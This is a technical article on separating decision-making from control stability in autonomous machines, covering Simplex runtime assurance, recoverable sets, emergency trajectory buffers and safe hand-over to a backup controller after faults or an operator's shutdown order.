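# Separating decision authority from control stability in autonomous systems

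## Why is cutting the power not enough?

Separating decision authority from control stability means designing an autonomous machine, such as a driverless truck, drone or walking robot, so that someone can switch off its decision-making software while it is still moving. This software, the primary planner, is complex and usually learned. When it is switched off, a small backup controller takes over the steering, brakes or motors and brings the machine to rest. This transfer of control is called the hand-over. The backup controller runs separately from the planner and is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same commands. Control engineers have studied such designs since the 1990s under the name Simplex.

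An emergency stop that cuts all power is often the right remedy for a lathe or a conveyor belt. It fails when a machine's motion needs constant correction, because cutting the power stops the planner but also disables whatever was steering or balancing the machine.

### Layers of control

Most autonomous machines divide the work of moving into layers, each of which hands the next a narrower task at a faster rate.

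| Layer | What it settles | Example for a truck | Typical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Goal and route | Which depot, by which motorway | Once per trip, or when something changes |
| Manoeuvre | What to do next | Stay in lane, overtake, give way | 1 to 10 times a second |
| Trajectory | Exact path and speed for the next few seconds | The line through a bend | About 10 times a second |
| Tracking | Corrections that keep the machine on the trajectory | Steering angle, braking force | 50 to 1,000 times a second |
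| Actuator | Forces and currents | Current in the steering motor | 1,000 times a second or more |

The rates are order-of-magnitude figures from common engineering practice and vary considerably between designs; walking robots are at the fast end. Road-vehicle engineers often use a coarser division from SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). In that division, as quoted in Ackermann's *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems* (2023), choosing destinations and waypoints is strategic, planning manoeuvres is tactical, and controlling the vehicle's motion through steering, acceleration and braking is operational. Tactical functions such as lane choice and overtaking take place over seconds, according to Connected Automated Driving's glossary entry *Minimal risk manoeuvre*.

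Decision authority is the power to choose goals, manoeuvres and paths, and it occupies the top three rows of the table. Control stability occupies the bottom two, and it means keeping the machine's motion bounded and close to the plan despite disturbances. The top rows pass down a reference, which is the path, speed or posture that the tracking layer follows, so whoever writes the reference decides where the machine goes.

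The tracking layer works by feedback. Every few milliseconds, it measures where the machine is, compares that with where the reference puts it, and issues a correction based on the difference. *Caroline* (Rauskolb, Berger and colleagues, 2014) describes a typical example, the steering controller of a driverless Volkswagen Passat that the Technische Universität Braunschweig entered in a 2007 race. The controller used two errors, the car's sideways distance from the path and the angle between the car's heading and the path's. A heading error makes the car drift sideways at roughly its speed times the error in radians. At 30 km/h, the speed the team designed the controller around, an error of one degree moves the car about 15 cm sideways every second. The controller also calculated in advance the steering angle needed for the curve ahead, so feedback only had to correct the remaining error.

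A machine under such control is stable if deviations caused by a gust or a bump stay small and die away. Having power does not guarantee this, because a controller that corrects too hard or acts on late measurements can make each swing larger than the last. Stability also does not depend on whether the reference is safe, so a perfectly stable controller will follow a path that leads into a wall.

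### Two calculations

Take a truck at 29 m/s (65 mph) on a bend of 600 m radius. It is about 2.6 m wide and sits in the middle of a lane of about 3.7 m, which leaves 0.55 m on either side. The planner develops a fault, and the safety system responds by cutting power to everything, steering included. Suppose that the front wheels straighten at once. The truck then leaves the curve in a straight line, and the gap between that line and the lane grows as

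y ≈ ½ (v²/R) t²

where v is the speed, R the radius and t the time. Here v²/R is 1.4 m/s², so the margin of 0.55 m is gone after about 0.9 s, within 26 m of road.

Braking delays the lane departure but does not prevent it, because the sideways error depends on the distance covered (y ≈ s²/2R). If the truck brakes at 5 m/s² from the same instant, it crosses the line after 0.97 s instead of 0.89 s and stops after 84 m, almost 6 m off its intended path. The model is crude because it assumes that the steering centres itself instantly. Real steering does not, and wheels that stayed at their old angle would keep the truck closer to its path for a while. If the only fault had been a frozen planner, though, a working tracking layer could have followed the planner's last trajectory for another few seconds.

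A standing robot needs no bend in the road to get into trouble. Model it as an inverted pendulum, a mass on top of a rigid rod 0.9 m long that pivots freely on the ground. Gravity accelerates a small lean θ in proportion to the lean itself:

θ″ = (g/l) θ, so that θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t √(g/l))

for a robot that starts at rest with a lean of θ₀. With g = 9.81 m/s² and l = 0.9 m, the square root is 3.3 per second. The hyperbolic cosine reaches 10 when its argument is about 3, which happens after 0.9 s. One degree of lean, which a bystander would hardly notice, has become ten. The model flatters the robot, too: rigid rods do not buckle, and unpowered knees do.

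The truck and the robot run out of time equally fast, but for different reasons. The truck's error grows with the square of time because the lane curves away from it, while the robot's grows almost exponentially because standing upright is unstable. A backup controller for a robot standing still therefore needs only a fixed reference posture and the robot's own tilt and joint sensors. A backup controller for the truck needs a description of the road ahead, which another component must already have supplied.

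### Stop categories

Factory engineers have long had a vocabulary for this. The standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories, which the robot maker's manual page Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* sets out:

- Category 0: the machine loses power immediately.
- Category 1: the machine comes to rest under control, and only then loses power.
- Category 2: the machine comes to rest under control and keeps its power afterwards.

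A category 0 stop cuts the machine's power. The industrial-drive maker Schneider Electric calls this kind of stop uncontrolled, as does the American machine-safety standard NFPA 79, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*. Without power the machine coasts, and the user has to make sure nobody is within reach until it stops. Loss of power can also release a load. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, warns in its technical manual that a leaking hydraulic line can let a robot arm drop on a worker.

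In these terms, the truck on the bend needs a category 1 stop, which keeps the steering and brakes working until the truck has stopped. The robot can either stay on its feet with the power on (category 2) or lower itself to the ground and then switch off (category 1). Standards for walking robots have to address this choice.

The factory categories do not carry over entirely, however. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes the controlled deceleration in a category 1 stop on the company's equipment as "not safety-relevant". Ordinary control does the braking, and no safety claim covers that phase. This is tolerable if a failed deceleration means a longer coast-down behind a fence. On a motorway bend, nearly all of the danger lies in the controlled phase, so a reliable power switch is not enough without a trustworthy backup controller.

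### Fault tolerance and the minimal risk condition

Engineers also classify systems by how they behave after a fault, using terms that begin with "fail-". Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that the automotive literature used these terms inconsistently. They proposed definitions based on whether the system remains in a safe state, meaning that it poses no unreasonable risk, and how well, if at all, it still performs its specified function.

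- A *fail-unsafe* system cannot maintain a safe state.
- A *fail-safe* system gives up its function and moves to a well-defined condition in order to maintain a safe state.
- A *fail-degraded* system goes on performing its function safely, but below its nominal performance.
- A *fail-operational* system goes on performing its function safely and at nominal performance or better.

Each label applies to a particular combination of faults. To label a whole system, an engineer would have to know every possible combination, which Stolte and colleagues call "challenging to say the least".

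Their example is a steering system with two electric motors on one rack and no mechanical link to a steering wheel. When motor A develops a fault, a protective mechanism stops it from exerting torque. Whether that is safe depends on motor B. If B alone can supply all the torque the vehicle requires, the steering is fail-operational. If B can supply less, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. Without motor B, shutting off motor A's torque produces the runaway truck in the calculation above. Stolte and colleagues avoid the term *fail-silent*, usually applied to components that stop sending any output after a failure, partly because a sudden absence of output also conveys information when a system has to be active all the time. If a steering motor stops producing output on a bend, the effect can be the same as a command to go straight on.

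Under the taxonomy, a system can also be fail-safe when one of its parts is fail-unsafe. If the normal driving software can no longer keep the vehicle in a safe state, but a separate function brings it to an acceptable stop, the vehicle as a whole is fail-safe for that fault. The case for a backup controller depends on this possibility.

For road vehicles, the end point of such a stop is called the minimal risk condition. J3016 defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or the automated driving system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The movement that leads to it is called the minimal risk manoeuvre. Ackermann notes that German and EU rules require automated vehicles to be able to reach this condition.

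A vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition and still be unsafe. For example, few people would call a truck safe if it had stopped in the middle lane of an unlit motorway, even though it is stable. Stolte and colleagues found that a draft of ISO 21448 equated the minimal risk condition with a safe state, whereas the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguished the two. They agree with ISO/TR 4804, because the risk in the condition that a vehicle actually reaches may still be above what is acceptable.

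The term "minimal risk condition" has a second ambiguity. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes between an *attainable* and an *expected* minimal risk condition. The attainable one is the best the vehicle can do given the limits of its surroundings, its mechanical parts and its automated driving system. The expected one ignores the limits of the driving system, so it describes where the vehicle should end up if its automation were capable enough. J3016's definition corresponds to the attainable version, but people often use the term in the expected sense. The distinction matters once the planner is off, because the hard shoulder may still be the expected place to stop, while a backup controller that can only brake in its lane attains something worse. The terminology for stopping is still developing. SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving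 System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (December 2025) offered a taxonomy of stops for driverless vehicles.

### Caroline and the two reasons for a hand-over

The Braunschweig car, Caroline, already partly separated decision-making from control. It was a finalist in DARPA's 2007 Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars. Its decision software worked out a path, a path-planning module refined it, and a separate control layer with strict timing guarantees drove the actuators.

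A watchdog program restarted processes that stopped sending regular heartbeat signals, and it triggered an emergency stop if a whole computer froze. The watchdog's gateway, the emergency buttons on top of the car and the receiver for a remote stop command formed a circuit that held a relay open. If any of them failed or someone activated it, the relay closed and operated the switch of the electric parking brake, which in a moving Passat also applies the main hydraulic brakes until the car stops. Rauskolb and colleagues report that the steering controller could still hold the car on its given course during this braking. There would normally have been a course to hold, because the decision software had to plan far enough ahead for the car to stop from its current speed. However, the emergency stop was designed to work even if all of the software failed, and in that case nothing would have steered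 the car while it braked.

Caroline's relay did not distinguish between a frozen computer and a person pressing a button, but the two have different design requirements. A hand-over after a fault happens only if the system detects the fault. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, class this as "reactive safety", a response to a condition that the system has observed or reliably inferred, and find that engineers handle most internal faults this way. The event that damaged the planner may also have damaged the sensors or the power supply, so the backup controller cannot assume that the rest of the machine is working.

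A deliberate order to disable the planner requires no diagnosis. The planner may be working as designed, and the operator may simply have lost confidence in its decisions. J3016's wording allows for this case, since it covers trips that *should not* continue as well as trips that cannot. The hardware is probably intact, which makes the backup controller's task easier, but the order can arrive while a car is overtaking or a legged robot has one foot in the air. An operator who no longer trusts the planner can hardly let it choose a convenient moment, so the backup controller has to be ready to take over at any point in the trip.

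## When can a simple controller safely take over?

Even a backup controller that works perfectly cannot stop a car that is 10 m from a wall and moving toward it at 20 m/s. Whether a hand-over succeeds depends on the machine's position and speed at that moment, so the system has to keep the machine out of states that the backup cannot handle. In the Simplex architecture, the switch does this by checking the primary planner's commands while the planner is still in control.

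Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described the Simplex architecture in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw's 2008 thesis, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, which Sha supervised, treats it as a general technique for combining a safe algorithm with one that has more features. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex as the runtime safety layer for machines that use large language and vision models in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*.

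### The sorting example

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a program that sorts lists. Suppose engineers can prove that Bubble Sort, a slow method, is correct, but cannot do the same for a complicated fast one. They put the two programs in separate virtual machines and try the fast one first. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any, then checks the order in one pass. A timer limits the attempt. If the fast program finishes in time and its list is in order, the system outputs that list. Otherwise, Bubble Sort sorts the list.

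The output is correct whatever the fast program does. Sha notes that this would remain true if a human did the fast sorting. The worst case is slower, because the user has to wait for the timer to run out and then for Bubble Sort to finish.

Driving is harder than sorting in two ways. A failed sorting attempt does no damage, because Bubble Sort can start from any arrangement of the items, but a bad steering command moves the car, possibly to a position from which no backup can recover. It may also be impossible to tell whether a control command is correct, whereas it is easy to check whether a list is in order. Sha's solution is to check the command's consequence instead. The switch accepts a command, even a poor one, if it would leave the machine in a state that the simple controller can still stabilise, and rejects it if it might not.

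### One control cycle

Engineers usually verify the backup controller and the switch, and leave the planner unverified. (The Simplex literature calls the planner the complex, advanced or high-performance controller.) Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a version that repeats the following steps in every control cycle:

1. Sensors measure the machine's state, for example its position and speed.
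2. The planner proposes a command.
3. The switch predicts the state that the machine would be in one cycle later if it carried out that command.
4. If the predicted state lies in the recoverable set, the switch passes the planner's command to the actuators.
5. If it does not, the switch passes on the backup controller's command.

A machine that starts in the recoverable set stays in it. If the switch accepts the planner's command, the machine will still be in the set one cycle later, because the switch has just checked that. If the switch rejects the command, the backup keeps the machine in the set, because engineers define the set so that it can. The same argument applies to every later cycle.

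The proof depends on the backup, the switch, the sensors and the prediction all being correct, but not on how the planner works. Engineers can therefore retrain or replace the planner without repeating the proof, which Hobbs and colleagues count among the main benefits of the approach.

### Defining and computing the recoverable set

Let x be the machine's state, f(x, u) the state one cycle later after a command u, and β(x) the command that the backup would give in state x. Let U be the set of forbidden states, such as collisions. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable set R as the largest set of states that meets two conditions:

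- if x is in R, then f(x, β(x)) is in R;
- no state in R is in U.

A machine that starts in R therefore stays there while the backup controls it, and never reaches a forbidden state. R is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not hit the wall yet but will.

R also depends on the backup controller. A backup that can brake and steer may recover from states in which one that can only brake would crash. The viability kernel is the largest such set that any controller could achieve within the actuators' limits.

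For most real machines, nobody can calculate R exactly, so engineers look for a smaller set that they can prove is recoverable. If their set is much too small, the switch intervenes unnecessarily and performance suffers. If it includes states that are not recoverable, the machine can crash.

One way to find such a set is to use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity V(x) that is zero at the backup's target state and that the backup always reduces. Because V can only fall, a machine that starts with V below some limit c will stay below it. Engineers then look for the largest c at which the region V ≤ c contains no forbidden state.

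Hobbs and colleagues work through the case of a mass on a straight track. Its position x₁ and its speed x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1. The backup accelerates the mass by −x₁ − x₂, so it acts like a spring and a damper. Their Lyapunov function is

V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²

and differentiating it along the motion gives

dV/dt = −0.2x₁² − 2x₂²

This is negative everywhere except at rest in the centre, so V falls from every other state. The region V ≤ 1 is an ellipse that fits inside the permitted square and covers about 69% of it. The backup can recover from some of the remaining states too, but this choice of V does not prove it.

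A Lyapunov function on its own shows that the machine will settle, but not that it will avoid obstacles on the way. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, therefore start from the backup controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which it brings the machine back to its reference, and remove the states that break a safety limit. They also require the backup to keep the machine within the remaining states.

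The other common method is reachability analysis, which bounds every state the machine could reach. Engineers begin with a set of possible starting states, to allow for measurement error, and add ranges for friction, delay and disturbances. They then compute an envelope that is certain to contain every motion under the backup controller. A starting state is recoverable if the envelope avoids all forbidden states and ends somewhere the machine can remain safely. For a car, this may mean standing still. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its envelope might end in a circle it can fly repeatedly.

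Lyapunov functions are hard to find for complicated machines, but checking one during operation takes very little computing. Reachability analysis works for more kinds of machines, and engineers can run it ahead of time or on board. The envelopes it computes are larger than the true set of possible motions, and the excess tends to grow as they extend further into the future.

### A braking car

For a car that brakes in a straight line, the recoverable set needs neither method. Suppose that the car is travelling at v = 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The backup can brake at b = 6 m/s², after a delay of τ = 0.3 s in which the car keeps its speed. It needs

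vτ + v²/(2b) = 6 + 33.3 = 39.3 m

to stop. The recoverable set consists of every combination of speed and gap in which the gap is at least vτ + v²/(2b). (Strictly, the state must also record how much of the delay is left once a hand-over has begun.)

A switch that waited until the gap was 39.3 m would be too late, because the planner's next command still has a whole cycle to run. Let the cycle be 0.1 s and let the planner be able to accelerate at 3 m/s². In one cycle the car covers

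20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.0 m

and its speed rises to 20.3 m/s. From there the backup needs

20.3 × 0.3 + 20.3²/12 = 40.4 m

The total is 42.4 m, and the switch must reject full acceleration if the gap is any smaller. A gentler command requires a smaller gap. If the planner proposes to coast for the next cycle, 41.3 m is enough, so at a gap of 42 m the switch would accept coasting but reject full acceleration.

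These distances are sensitive to the assumptions behind them:

| Assumption | Gap at which the switch must act |
|---|---|
| As above | 42.4 m |
| The car goes on accelerating during the 0.3 s delay | 45.7 m |
| The road is wet and braking reaches only 4 m/s² | 59.6 m |
| Braking reaches only 4 m/s² and the delay is 0.4 s | 61.6 m |

A reachability analysis that allowed for all of these conditions together would require a gap of 68.2 m, even on a dry road. Overestimating the available braking is worse than being too cautious. If engineers set the switch for braking at 6 m/s² and the road allows only 4 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s (42 km/h), even though the switch and the backup both work as designed.

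### If the order can come at any moment

In the cases so far, the switch handed over control because the planner was about to make a mistake, but a deliberate order can also interrupt a planner that is working well.

Suppose the car is 30 m behind a stationary lorry, still travelling at 20 m/s, and the planner is about to steer into a free lane. The manoeuvre would succeed, but only if the planner stays in control to complete it. The operator then presses the button, and a backup that can only brake in its lane takes over. After the delay, 24 m remain, and the car hits the lorry at 10.6 m/s (38 km/h).

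If the order can come at any moment, the machine must always be inside the recoverable set. To keep it there, the switch has to restrict the planner throughout normal operation, rejecting even some commands that the planner could have carried out safely. Fitting a backup controller and a button is not enough. In the example, the car would have to be clear of the lorry's lane before the gap closed to about 40 m.

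This makes every trip slower, whether or not anyone presses the button. On a bend where the car can see only 25 m of clear road, the stopping formula limits it to 15.6 m/s (56 km/h), before any allowance for the planner's next cycle. A planner that could swerve around an obstacle might be able to justify a higher speed, but the limit has to be safe for a backup that can only brake.

Aircraft designers have accepted a restriction of this kind. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler secondary one based on the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in use for more than 25 years. When the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the flight conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

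The guarantee holds even when the radio link is slow. The car travels farther before it begins to brake, but it is still recoverable whenever the order arrives.

Other road users are a more serious difficulty because a car that cuts in and brakes can push the machine out of the recoverable set without any command from the planner. Engineers can account for this by assuming a limit on how sharply others brake or turn, but doing so shrinks the set. Without such a limit, the guarantee covers only the planner's errors.

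### Checking reachability on board

Engineers have traditionally run reachability analysis at design time because it takes so much computing. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) describes running it on a one-tenth-scale racing car at speeds of up to 1.5 m/s. Twenty times a second, a switch took the planner's latest command and computed boxes containing every position the car could reach in the next second if the command stayed the same. If a box touched a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, the switch handed control to a backup controller that steered towards the largest gap.

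The computation was limited to 25 ms. It began with a coarse set of boxes and halved the time step as many times as the limit permitted. Stopping early gave larger boxes and more false alarms, but the boxes still contained every motion possible under the model. The software ran on ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee timing, and occasionally missed a deadline.

Before connecting the switch, Musau and colleagues used the same test to grade three planners in one-minute runs. A neural network trained by imitation crashed repeatedly at speeds above 0.5 m/s, even on an empty track. The gap-following program crashed least often, yet the test labelled a relatively large share of its commands unsafe because it often steered close to walls and other cars. A high share of unsafe labels therefore did not reliably indicate a bad planner.

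Unlike the recoverable-set check, their test shows only that the planner's current command will not cause a collision within a second. A deliberate hand-over requires proof that the *backup* can avoid a collision. Musau and colleagues based the one-second horizon on the car's stopping time, which helps if the backup brakes along the same path, but their backup steers instead, and they did not formally verify it. Their design supports the claim that a small on-board computer can bound a car's motion fast enough, but it does not show that an operator could safely disable the planner at any time.

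### Building the set from precomputed parts

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between the design stage and the trip. Its example is a wheeled parcel-delivery robot, which must stay within 1 m of its path to avoid leaving the pavement. The backup controller steers towards a point a little further along the path.

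Whether this backup can recover depends on how sharply the path bends. At the design stage, Jäger and colleagues divided the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and computed, for each range, the sideways and heading errors from which the backup could return to the path without breaking the 1 m limit. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the backup. During the trip, the robot estimates the curvature ahead and keeps only the states that are recoverable in every range it may meet. This set is at least as large as one that has to hold for all curvatures, so the switch can leave the planner in control in more states.

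The check takes up little of the 50 ms control period. Over 81,749 cycles on the robot, it took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst. The team has not yet explained why the worst time is so much longer than the average, and a safety case would depend on the worst time.

The robot could also choose between a slow backup that recovers from more states and a fast one that recovers sooner. In simulation, with both backups available, the planner could drift an average of 0.44 m from the path before the switch stepped in, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m when only one was available. This is a small gain for the added complexity.

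Jäger and colleagues then tested how far ahead the switch had to predict. They injected faults into the planner's commands and recorded the largest distance from the path. In the more realistic simulation and on the robot, the following figures come from circular paths:

| Prediction | Simulation that matches the model | Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
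| 1 cycle (0.05 s) | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 cycles | not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 cycles | not tested | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 cycles (0.75 s) | not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

In the first simulation, the robot followed the equations exactly, and predicting one cycle ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs. The physical robot broke the limit with the same setting. It stayed within 1 m in every set-up only when the switch predicted 15 cycles ahead, which makes the switch hand over control much earlier. The violations at 10 cycles happened with the pair of backups, when the robot changed directly to the fast backup during a recovery.

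As in the wet-road problem, the proof holds for the model, and Jäger and colleagues found the extra margin for the real robot by trial. They hope to replace this tuning with certified bounds by including effects such as wheel slip in the design-stage analysis. They also let a neural network that had learned from human driving steer the robot around an urban test track, with a prediction of 12 cycles. The robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path and no intervention lasted longer than 1.05 s, but they did only three runs.

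### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, a planner that proposed an unrecoverable command stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. Hobbs and colleagues call a switch *latched* if it keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a person's approval. An *unlatched* switch returns control as soon as the planner's command passes the test again.

An unlatched switch can alternate rapidly between the two controllers, which engineers call chatter. In the braking example, a planner that keeps commanding acceleration near the edge of the recoverable set could make the command jump between acceleration at 3 m/s² and braking at 6 m/s² up to ten times a second. If the model is right, the car still cannot leave the set, because the proof covers any pattern of switching. But the alternation can wear out actuators, frighten passengers and degrade control within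 the set. Two controllers that are each stable can also produce growing oscillations if the system switches between them at the wrong moments.

The usual remedy is to set stricter conditions for returning control to the planner than for taking it away. Musau and colleagues required 30 control periods (1.5 s) of safe commands before the planner could resume. Jäger and colleagues' 2025 design sets a minimum time under the backup (the dwell time) and also checks the planner's next command. Their 2026 design has no fixed waiting time and returns control once the Lyapunov function has fallen below a set fraction of its limit.

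Phan and colleagues used distance to decide when a small simulated rover should switch controllers. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover handed over to the backup controller if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m. The planner got control back only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 m away.

Their system, Neural Simplex, is also designed to make later hand-overs less likely. While the backup drives, the neural network continues to produce unexecuted commands, and a training program penalises those that would have led out of the recoverable set. Phan and colleagues started the rover from 10,000 random positions in a field of 12 obstacles, and the switch intervened in 456 of the runs. These interventions provided about 71,000 training updates. The team tested the network without the switch from 1,000 starting positions, before and after retraining. The number of runs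 with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number in which the rover reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

They repeated the exercise with a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Here the backup turns the pump off. Since no controller can take insulin back out of the body, a state is recoverable only if the patient's blood sugar will stay above the safe minimum after the pump stops. The team deliberately undertrained the network, and the switch intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

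Another experiment, on balancing an inverted pendulum, shows that the switch can affect what a planner learns. During training, Phan and colleagues replaced each unrecoverable command with the backup's command and trained the network on the replacement. The finished network proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. When they instead penalised the network for its own unrecoverable commands, it proposed none. A planner trained without consequences for its errors may come to depend completely on the switch.

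All of these results come from simulations in which the switch had an accurate model and complete information about the state. Neural Simplex also suits accidental faults better than deliberate disabling. An operator who has lost confidence in the planner would not want it to keep learning in the background and then retake control automatically. After a deliberate order to disable the planner, the switch should stay latched until a person releases it.

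### Jumps in the command

Even a single hand-over can be abrupt. If the planner is commanding an acceleration of 3 m/s² and the backup immediately commands full braking, the commanded acceleration drops by 9 m/s². That sudden change can itself be dangerous on a loose surface or with standing passengers.

Designers often avoid a hard switch when they want a smoother transition. *Blending* mixes the two controllers' commands and gives the backup more weight as the machine approaches the edge of the recoverable set. A *safety filter* changes the planner's command by the smallest amount that keeps the machine safe. Hobbs and colleagues regard such filters as a solution to chatter. Jäger and colleagues are less convinced, because small fluctuations near the edge can turn the filter's constraint on and off repeatedly. They also warn that blended commands may cancel each other out, as when one controller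 steers left and the other right.

This dispute matters little when an operator deliberately disables the planner, because both methods still use the planner's command. After the shutdown order, the planner's influence must fall to zero, and the backup must smooth the transition alone. It can do this by running continuously in the background, starting its commands from the actuators' actual positions, and changing them gradually. Control engineers call this bumpless transfer.

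Gradual braking increases the stopping distance, however. If the backup in the example increases its braking evenly over half a second after the initial delay, the car needs about 5 m more to stop. The switch would then have to reject the planner's acceleration at 47.5 m instead of 42.4 m.

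## What does the backup follow once planning has stopped?

A backup controller that brakes a car on a bend also has to steer it, so it needs a path. The hand-over has just disabled the planner, which supplied the paths. Designers therefore usually have the planner compute an emergency trajectory, which is a path and speed profile to a stop, while it is still in control. A memory called the trajectory buffer stores the latest emergency trajectory that has passed a check, and the backup follows it after the hand-over.

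Kodiak AI's driverless trucks fall back on a trajectory planned in advance. Duvallet explains in *Fallback* that the company's planner produces it alongside the normal trajectory. A controller on a separate safety computer follows the normal trajectory until a system monitoring more than 1,000 components detects a serious fault, such as a flat tyre, a severed cable or a sensor knocked off by debris. The controller then switches to the fallback. Duvallet says the fallback is planned ahead because it is too late to start working out a response after such a fault.

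### How the buffer works

In its strictest form, the buffer goes through the following steps in every control cycle:

1. The planner proposes its next command.
2. The planner or a separate program adds an emergency trajectory that starts where this command would leave the machine and ends in a stop.
3. A check predicts what would happen if the machine carried out the whole sequence.
4. If the sequence is safe, it replaces the one in the buffer. If it is unsafe, or the check does not finish in time, the buffer keeps the old sequence.
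5. The machine carries out the first command in the buffer and deletes it.

Suppose the cycle lasts 0.1 s and the buffer holds the sequence "drive on for 0.1 s, then brake to a stop". The car drives on for one cycle. Each time the planner's next proposal passes the check, the car postpones the stop and drives on for another cycle. If a proposal fails, the car follows the next command in the buffer and starts to brake.

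An order to disable the planner has the same effect as a failed proposal, because no new sequence arrives and the car continues with the old one. The operator does not have to wait for a convenient moment to give the order.

In *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments*, Vaskov, Kousik and colleagues (2019) give every trajectory a moving phase, a braking phase and a stopped phase. The planner has until the end of the moving phase to find a new trajectory, and if it finds none, the robot brakes. Vaskov and colleagues tested the method in thousands of simulations and demonstrated it on a Segway and a small electric vehicle.

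The guarantee is that the robot will not be at fault in a collision, provided that its predictions cover everywhere the obstacles might go. It does not rule out collisions, because other road users can always cause one. Under the guarantee's definition, a stationary robot is never at fault, which is reasonable for a delivery robot on a pavement but lenient for a truck stopped in a motorway lane.

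### Why a valid stop is always available

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that the buffer never runs out of safe manoeuvres. Their proof depends on *permanently safe* command sequences. A sequence is permanently safe from a given state if, under every disturbance the model allows, the machine stays within its safety limits while it carries out the commands and then repeats the last one forever. The last command might tell a car to keep its brakes on, or an aircraft to fly straight on a course that leads away from all other aircraft.

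The proof is by induction:

- At the start, the buffer holds a permanently safe sequence. For a parked car, "stay parked" is enough.
- Suppose that the buffer holds a permanently safe sequence in the current cycle. After the machine has carried out the first command, the remaining commands are permanently safe from the new state, because they are the rest of a motion that was already safe.
- The buffer accepts a replacement only if the replacement is permanently safe too.

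The buffer therefore holds a permanently safe sequence in every later cycle, whatever the planner proposes.

This removes much of the work of computing a recoverable set, because the buffer only has to check that one recovery works from the machine's current state. In the braking example, the sequence "accelerate for one cycle, then stop" passes this check only if the car is at least 42.4 m from the obstacle, the same minimum distance that the recoverable-set method gives.

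In Black-Box Simplex, the program that proposes the emergency sequences does not have to be correct, unlike the verified backup in the original Simplex architecture. It can be a neural network or an unreliable optimiser, because the check rejects bad sequences. Sequences are proposed and checked before the hand-over, so afterwards the machine only has to play back one that passed.

The check and the model it uses must now be proved correct, so overestimating the brakes is as dangerous here as it was for the switch. Mehmood and colleagues point out that safety alone is easy to achieve, since a check that rejected everything would be safe. They therefore prove a second theorem, that the planner keeps full control if each of its commands leaves some safe sequence available, the backup program always finds such a sequence, and the check always accepts it. Real components will often fail to meet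 these conditions, which will cause unnecessary braking.

### Robots and F-16s

Mehmood and colleagues tested the architecture on two simulated problems. In the first, robots started at equal distances around a circle of radius 10 and had to cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 of each other. One optimiser planned the crossing and another planned the escape, which sent all the robots outwards. The team cut both optimisers' calculations short to make them unreliable.

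With seven robots, the escape program proposed two paths that crossed at the eleventh step. The check rejected the proposal, and the robots followed the previous sequence to safety. The team deliberately did not return control to the planner in this run, so the run also shows what would happen after an operator switched the planner off. In a second run, with 12 robots, the planner was allowed to resume, and the check rejected ten proposals. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724.

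The second problem used a detailed flight model of the F-16 fighter. The aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle at 807 ft/s (about 250 m/s), and the planner's only command to each one was to continue to the far side. The escape program consisted of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had mainly analysed encounters between two aircraft. The check accepted a sequence only if every pair stayed at least 1,500 ft apart and the aircraft ended up nearly level, with the distances between them growing for several seconds.

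| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the neural networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

In the four-aircraft case, both versions were safe, but the neural networks alone sent the aircraft on much longer detours. With 15 aircraft, the buffer produced a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

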